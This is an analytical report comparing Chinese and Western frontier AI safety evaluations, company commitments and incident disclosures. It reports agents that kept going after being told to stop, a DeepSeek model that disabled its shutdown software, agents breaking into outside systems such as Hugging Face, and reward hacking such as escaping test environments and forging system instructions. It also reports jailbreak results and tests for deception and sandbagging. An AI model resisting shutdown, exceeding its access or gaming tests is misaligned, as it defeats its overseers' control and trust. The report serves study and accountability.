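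An AI agent self-replicates, for example, if it copies its parameters, its software and everything else it needs to run onto other machines without human supervision. The relevant ability is completing all those steps. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's online outline, classes the model's own tendency to undermine control as the threat source for loss of control. The environment depends on the access that people give the model. An agent with a company's passwords and cloud account can reach other machines to copy itself to, while the same model in a simple chat window cannot.

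The red line here might be copies running on machines that nobody can find or switch off. A plausible yellow line would be an agent copying itself to a second computer during a test, after learning that its operators plan to replace it. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment, perhaps by cutting off the agent's access to other machines. In the red zone, the developer should stop development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

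The laboratory's framework is more permissive than the Beijing statement, which, read literally, prohibits developing any system able to copy itself. Under the framework, a company could keep selling such a system with restrictions. That hinders innovation less, but it makes safety depend on whether the restrictions work.

### The laboratory's tests of Chinese and Western models

The 2025 assessment covered 18 models, eight from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. The researchers measured the models' general capability with 12 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and reasoning, then tested for seven frontier risks.

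| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking contests and attacks carried out by the model alone | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Dangerous knowledge, fixing errors in laboratory procedures, and refusal of harmful requests | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes in the opinions of people or other models after a dialogue | Most yellow |
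| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

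No model crossed a red line, but newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. By the laboratory's own measurements, the industry was therefore moving away from the 45-degree line in these areas.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the assessment by testing 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five Western, on five of the risks. They found that reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones, and that flaws in as little as 1 to 5 percent of the training data could make a model dishonest about subjects unrelated to that data. In hacking contests, the models solved easy and medium problems but failed at long plans and rarely recovered when their first attempt went wrong.

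The hacking result went out of date within months. The laboratory's update covered only models collected by 31 January, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The laboratory's tests have much in common with British and American ones. It tested agents with Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and took its hacking problems from CyBench, an American benchmark. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frontier developers' safety frameworks concentrate on similar risks, and several companies included manipulation, misalignment or self-replication for the first time in 2025. The laboratory's seven risk areas don't include content security, so its programme is closer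 to Western safety testing than to the Chinese government's compulsory tests.

Shared tools could also make it easier for countries to accept each other's results, which Zhou proposed at the TC260 working group's first meeting. But access to models matters as much as the choice of test. The laboratory assessed models that were already available, and it could have withdrawn or altered only a few of them. For the rest, a "red" finding would be advice to another developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations during training, when a developer can still stop. Neither of the laboratory's assessments includes InternLM, its own family of models, so they don't show how well the laboratory follows its own law.

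The state-backed tester CAICT also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when results for the rest would appear. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding (2026) corrected an earlier ChinAI conclusion that the benchmark had narrowed, which had overlooked CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

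### Zeng Yi's benchmark and Concordia AI's monitor

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test from Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, evaluated 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech and privacy to robots, scientific research and loss of control. The researchers asked for harmful material directly, then repeated the tests with five "jailbreak" methods, which use misleading instructions to get around a model's safeguards.

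Nearly all the models did well on familiar kinds of harmful content. They did much worse on tests involving agents, scientific misuse, social manipulation and existential risk. Some agents kept pursuing a goal when people told them to stop. Tong and colleagues think developers have had longer to train models against the familiar risks, and that many safeguards still react to forbidden words rather than to the user's intent.

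In the benchmark's ranking of 18 models, Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent. Llama looked robust when testers asked directly, but jailbreaks raised the attack success rate severalfold or more. Any graph with "safety" on one axis can therefore mislead, because a model can score well on ordinary questions by learning which phrases to refuse.

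Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and gives each model separate capability and safety scores and a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

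The developers' records differed within countries as well as between them. The risk index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Misuse risks rose and later fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Many safeguards were weak at that time. Only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test using 31 jailbreak methods. On one biology test, 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful requests. Only four models scored above 80 on honesty. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities and intentions.

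In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards had improved but loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If the new version uses different tests or a different scale, some of the increase could come from the change in measurement, though a severalfold rise is hard to dismiss.

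Concordia AI also helped write the laboratory's framework, so the monitor and the laboratory's assessments are not fully independent of each other. Zeng's group provides a useful check because it used its own benchmark and also found that safeguards were weaker against the newer, more extreme dangers than against familiar ones.

### Whether making a model safer makes it less capable

The fairest way to test this claim would be to give safety training to only one of two copies of the same model, then compare both on the same capability tests. Comparing different companies' models is less reliable, since a rich company can afford both better engineers and more safety staff. GPT-5 had the best score on one of Concordia AI's tests of biological skill, and the GPT family also had a low risk index. A leading model can evidently be fairly safe, but we can't tell from these results what OpenAI gave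 up to make it so.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments is close to the ideal. They trained models to be harder to manipulate, then measured how far the models' stated opinions moved after another model tried to persuade them. The training reduced this movement by up to 62.36 percent without lowering general capability.

This is evidence against an unavoidable technical trade-off, at least for one risk. The example is favourable, though, because few users want a model that changes its answers under pressure. "Up to" also describes only the best result, and the same researchers developed and tested the method. A useful further test would check whether the trained models still change their answers when given a good reason, since a model that ignores corrections would be less useful and arguably less safe.

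Other safety measures in the same update reduced capability little but improved safety only slightly. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working. Reducing the share of flawed training data made models only slightly more honest. Evaluating a measure that preserves capability therefore also requires checking how much it improves safety.

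ForesightSafety Bench provides the main evidence for a trade-off. Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long chains of reasoning, was more vulnerable than ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues conclude that, among models of the same design and size, extreme reasoning performance often reduces safety.

A single pair of models can't support a conclusion that strong. The comparison shows how safety changed when DeepSeek pursued more capability, but it doesn't test whether making a model safer reduces its capability. DeepSeek may simply have put less effort into safety training for Speciale. In a counterexample from the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted attacks on the basic safety tests much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tong and colleagues themselves attribute such changes mainly to how safety methods and specialised training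 interact, which developers can at least partly control.

Concordia AI's results for reasoning models fall between these cases, because these models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. In the laboratory's 2025 assessment, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems when it reasoned step by step and 33.3 when it didn't. On Yang and colleagues' graph, a model like this moves right without moving up, which takes it further from the 45-degree line. But the result is not evidence that more safety work would have prevented the 43-point gain.

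Chinese content rules may also reduce a model's capability. According to Ding, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". Training a model to avoid such content even in its reasoning may interfere with the reasoning that makes it good at other tasks. The 6 percent figure doesn't measure whether this happens.

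Making a model safer sometimes means deliberately weakening a dangerous skill. Moonshot made its Kimi model worse at cyberattacks by removing related material from its training data. Developers can still hope to avoid damaging related skills, such as finding security holes for the people who need to repair them. Safety work can also improve a skill that customers would pay for. Liu and colleagues set an attacking AI against a defending one in repeated rounds and found that this increased the success rate of repairs.

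### The Western argument that safety makes models useful

Western researchers call capability lost to safety training an "alignment tax". Those who think the tax is small or negative often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human intentions. It also helped make chatbots pleasant and practical to use. Yang and colleagues, who place the method in their intervenable layer, similarly credit it with better performance.

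This argument goes further than the AI-45° Law. If safety research reliably made models more useful, companies would do it for profit and would hardly need a rule to keep safety and capability in balance. Yang and colleagues describe safety as lagging far behind, so they evidently don't expect that to happen unaided. But they warn that the imbalance could undermine public trust and limit adoption, which is also the reason the Singapore Consensus gives for thinking safety helps innovation.

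Whether safety makes a model more useful depends on the risk and the user. Almost every customer wants an agent that is honest about what it has done and stops when told to. By contrast, a legitimate biologist gains nothing when a safeguard against biological weapons makes a model refuse a question, and may lose time. This reasoning suggests that commercial incentives should favour work on loss of control over work on misuse, but Concordia AI's May 2026 report showed the opposite pattern.

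One possible explanation is that refusals are easier to train and count than honesty. Another is that a company could be blamed for a cyberattack well before loss of control over a superintelligence became possible. Developers may also lack good methods, as Liu and colleagues' weak results with reminders and cleaner data suggest. In that case, the obstacle is more a shortage of effective safety techniques than a conflict between safety and capability, and Zhou's call for equal progress would require more research before it required sacrificing any capability.

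Safety work may delay a model's release even if it doesn't reduce the model's capability. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety requirements, which include stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow its releases. It had paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

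## Company safety commitments and what companies publish

A company about to release a profitable model has strong reasons to decide that it is safe enough. Voluntary commitments address this by having companies state in advance what they will test, what they will publish and when they will stop. In 2024, leading developers signed two sets of commitments, one at an international summit in Seoul and one through a Chinese industry body. Their conduct since is good evidence of how companies weigh safety against commercial interests, partly because some of those that loosened a promise explained why.

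### The Seoul and Alliance commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 initial signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

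China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is CAICT, followed with its own safety pledge in December 2024. The 17 initial signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and a ByteDance subsidiary (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has the full list). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed both this pledge and the Seoul commitments. It was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025).

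| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Attack models in tests before each release or update, and check large models' reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| Limits | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
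| Risks that a company cannot reduce | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders | Encrypt user data, detect tampering with training data, and test infrastructure for weaknesses |
| Open release | Not covered | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a leader and set up a specialist team |
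| Publication | A safety framework by the next summit, plus information on how the company carries it out | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Research | Risks to society from frontier models | Bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| Breach | No penalty | No penalty |

Only the Seoul signatories promised to stop, with no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. An Alliance signatory could find a severe risk, follow its own procedure for reducing it, and still release the model if the procedure failed. But the Seoul promise is weakened by letting each company set its own thresholds and change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons.

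Singer suggests that red lines are missing in China because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Alliance's membership probably mattered as well, because signatories such as China Mobile and the face-recognition company Megvii have more use for rules on data protection than for rules on models that copy themselves.

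Neither group of companies faces a fine for breaking its promises. Those that made commitments in Seoul agreed to explain themselves to the public. The Alliance's members accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" but did not decide who would check their compliance. A Chinese company may still risk more by ignoring its pledge, since CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. Singer adds that recommendations from the Alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, companies' voluntary safety frameworks also provided a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

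Observers already had reason to doubt unenforced promises when the Seoul signatories made theirs. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the British institute the agreed access by late April 2024.

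### What followed in China

CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), issued through CnAISDA in July 2025, succeeded the earlier Chinese pledge and has seven commitments instead of six. It adds material on international cooperation and the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but drops the promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The revision therefore moved closer to Western concerns about misuse and further from those about loss of control. Companies still do not promise to stop. CAICT said it would implement the framework through disclosure campaigns and testing.

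By one count, leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for individual models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result specific to that model. Only nine had one at or before launch, when it would most help someone deciding whether to use the model. SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. Seven of the nine developers had signed the Alliance's pledge, directly or through a subsidiary; Moonshot and StepFun were not among the initial signatories.

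The percentage exaggerates the problem in several ways. According to Arab48's report on the study (2026), SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly, published everything, and released the model in ten sizes would score one out of ten, even if the nine smaller versions could do nothing dangerous. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because they name and divide their models differently. The study period also begins nearly four years before the Alliance's pledge, at a time when hardly anyone expected such reports.

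SemiAnalysis could not see private tests. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a general document that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, but a reader cannot tell what it did for a given release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* made this complaint about V3.2, though it judged that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

SemiAnalysis did not publish a comparable figure for American companies, whose disclosure is also uneven. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* summarises a Stanford AI Index finding that most frontier laboratories publish comparable results for capability but not for safety, fairness or security. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that Stanford tracked.

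SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Small variants cannot explain this finding, because a single full report would have made it false.

Concordia AI's count is more favorable to the companies, with five of ten leading Chinese firms reporting results. The two findings are compatible. If a company needs only one published result to qualify, half of the companies could qualify even if nearly all of their models had no published results.

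Chinese industry insiders had answered this kind of criticism months before SemiAnalysis published its count, saying in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and that critics should not judge them through a Western lens. This is a fair point about which dangers to test for, since Chinese law gives developers its own long list. It is a weaker defence of publishing nothing, because the Alliance's members promised to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about potential risks. They did not promise to publish test results for each model, though, so a company could keep that promise and still do badly on SemiAnalysis's count.

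Chinese law probably explains much of why the country's developers publish so little about safety. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's abilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A company that treats safety this way has little reason to report on it to anyone but its regulator.

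Publishing safety results can also hurt a company. DeepSeek disclosed in a technical paper that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cited this figure to criticize DeepSeek, and reported that simple jailbreaks had also produced instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. A competitor that published nothing would have given critics less evidence to use. CAICT's evaluations expose companies to less of this criticism because, as *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, CAICT omits company names from most of the results it reports.

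Some Chinese companies have recently changed their safety practices. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which widened access to the model step by step, among the most significant safety measures any Chinese developer has taken. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department.

Outside groups have also begun to publish safety findings that companies do not. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In 39 percent of trials where it received only a warning, the model disabled software meant to shut it down. The rate was 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls such a public assessment by a Chinese group unusual.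 Fangcun had access only through DeepSeek's public interface, and cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

### How Western companies changed their promises

Signatories have kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks better than their promise to stop. Publication was the easiest promise to check, and the deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) reports that 12 companies published frameworks in 2025 and describes implementation as mixed.

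OpenAI added an exception for competition in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective.

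These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest, but the condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second one adds less danger than the first. A careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards without breaking its own rules.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make tests for disinformation optional. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, the company by then wanted to spend less time on testing. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the document for committing OpenAI to little, and said that OpenAI had not worked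 out what to do about models that reached its highest level of danger, "Critical".

Anthropic changed its safety commitments more than once. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, its policy included general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the change appeared in a marked-up PDF but not in the main version history.

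Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The company gave competition as a reason. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argued that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

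Commenters on the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether Anthropic's old policy promised a pause regardless of what others did. One points to earlier discussion of escape clauses. Another finds it odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others do not". GovAI interprets the old policy as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic's argument may well be correct. A pause by one company does little good if a less careful company takes its place, and Anthropic can hardly study the most capable models if it stops building them. But any company could make the same argument at any time, including one that mainly feared for its revenue, and no developer would pause if they all accepted it.

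There is less evidence on Google. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among companies that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute credits Google with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally. However, it could not establish which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of senior management. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive shared Anthropic's doubt that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

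These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. But they may not count as breaches, since signatories can revise their approach if they explain why, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave explanations. Both cited competition as their reason for loosening their rules. The law, however, has pushed companies to publish more. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to explain how it was meeting Californian and European requirements, and said that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

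### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's criticism

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the firm promise to pause but introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. In one resulting review, METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

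Anthropic's second report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have disclosed the gap.

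Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, after about 11 weeks of work with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. It concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

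Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. METR's estimate is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The criticism is still serious because METR had read a private version of the August report and other unpublished data as well as the public text.

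METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might have helped other developers go faster. Anthropic therefore had both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a further reason to worry about what investors would read.

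### One scale for American, Chinese and European companies

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies from all three places on the same 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, assigned the grades from evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
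|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

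The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five companies with American owners average 1.78. But xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral scored lowest, even though it is based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law of the three jurisdictions, and was among the first companies to sign the safety commitments in Seoul.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. The panel attributed their ratings more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative. It called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" towards existential risk, though no company scored above D+ on that subject.

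The institute campaigns for slower development, and some of its indicators reflect that. Companies can earn credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own questionnaire. Several other indicators concern Western or international schemes, such as the EU code and the Seoul commitments. This probably lowers the Chinese companies' grades on information sharing, where all three received a D or D-. It cannot explain their low grades on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not.

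### Admitting that agents broke into other systems

Reporting an incident tests a company's openness more than publishing a safety plan does, because the company has to describe its own failure. OpenAI published an account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

The American companies deserve some credit for these accounts, since no comprehensive federal rule required them to inform the public. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes that the victim told the public about the break-in before OpenAI published its own account. OpenAI therefore had little to gain by hiding the incident.

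Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 has also issued guidelines for grading and handling AI incidents, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks. In *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes a bill in the US Congress, the Frontier Act, that would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

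Colville therefore looked for admissions in the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026. Many concern reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In an early example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using points to measure success, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. An agent that can use a computer has more ways to cheat, such as searching the internet for test answers.

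The Chinese papers contain a good deal of this:

- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- DeepSeek's model found another route to GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early training.
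- Alibaba found that its own Qwen3.8 tried to leave its test environment to get answers, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to do so of the models it compared.

No Chinese laboratory has reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked another organisation, and Colville found no evidence of this from outside evaluators. Chinese agents may have done less damage because they are less capable, or because their developers run fewer demanding cybersecurity tests. There may also have been incidents that only the authorities know about. Agents from both countries clearly show a tendency to cheat, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that Chinese safeguards are better.

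Politics makes silence more likely in China than in the United States. Colville notes that public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. Z.ai's experience suggests that even a company willing to publish may have trouble doing so. Z.ai published a list of software weaknesses that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says future findings will appear in state databases. There is a reasonable security argument for controlling such information, because attackers read it too, but the state now decides what the public sees.

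MiniMax and Moonshot have been less forthcoming than DeepSeek under the same laws, so law and politics cannot fully explain what companies publish. MiniMax has written openly about models that game their rewards in mathematical proofs, but it has not said whether its agents try to leave their test environments. It may be protecting its reputation, or its staff may never have checked.

### What holding back costs a company

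In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. The company strengthened its safeguards during the pause and began rewriting its safety framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), containing autonomous models may now take substantial computing power.

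The pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay while its rivals continue. It is weaker evidence that advance promises work, because OpenAI acted after an incident, and by then its models had reached the "Critical" level, where in 2025 the company had not settled how it would respond.

Governments can also impose a delay. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, on national security grounds. That same month, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. If he was right, a three-month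 delay would have used up a third to a half of that lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about competitors in their policies because a company that pauses alone cannot count on its rivals to pause too.

Several people told the Asia Society that US restrictions on computing power can undermine safety work in China. They have an interest in saying so, since Chinese companies want the chips. The claim is still plausible, because safety tests and training runs need the same machines, and a laboratory with too few of them has to delay one or the other.

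## Who pays for safety research in each setting

Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the survey of Beijing students, argued in ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that the main bottleneck for AI safety in China is material rather than ideological. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London, but in China, Corvino writes, "it's more of a hobby." Corvino met many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on safety full-time, but hardly anyone would employ them outside an underfunded PhD track and a handful of posts.

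If Corvino is right, the lack of funding helps explain why so many leading Chinese scientists express concern while so few Chinese institutions specialise in safety. The claim is mainly about independent research, which neither the state nor an AI developer directs and which Corvino thinks has "basically no money". This is an informed judgement, but EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that no available figures show how much independent Chinese groups receive.

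### Why little Chinese charity reaches AI safety

China has enough rich people to finance a safety field, and Corvino thinks one or two committed billionaires would be enough. The essay compares Chinese and American wealth and giving:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations in 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
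| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

American billionaires have nearly four times the wealth of Chinese ones, but American donations are about 27 times as large as Chinese donations. Most of the gap comes from individuals, who gave roughly $370 billion in the United States and less than $5 billion in China. Corporate giving differs much less, at about $39 billion and $16 billion. This matters for AI safety because a rich person can back an unfashionable cause more freely than a company, which has to consider what officials and customers will think.

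(The Chinese total covers gifts of money and goods to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, so the two countries' figures may not include the same kinds of giving. A difference in definitions is unlikely to account for a gap this large.)

Corvino attributes part of the problem to the 2016 Charity Law, which requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poor families, but did not want charities to become an independent source of political organisation. Article 4 puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. Corvino treats that clause as part of the 2016 law, while EconoTimes dates it to a 2023 amendment. If EconoTimes is right, Party control over charity became more explicit just as frontier AI was becoming a public issue.

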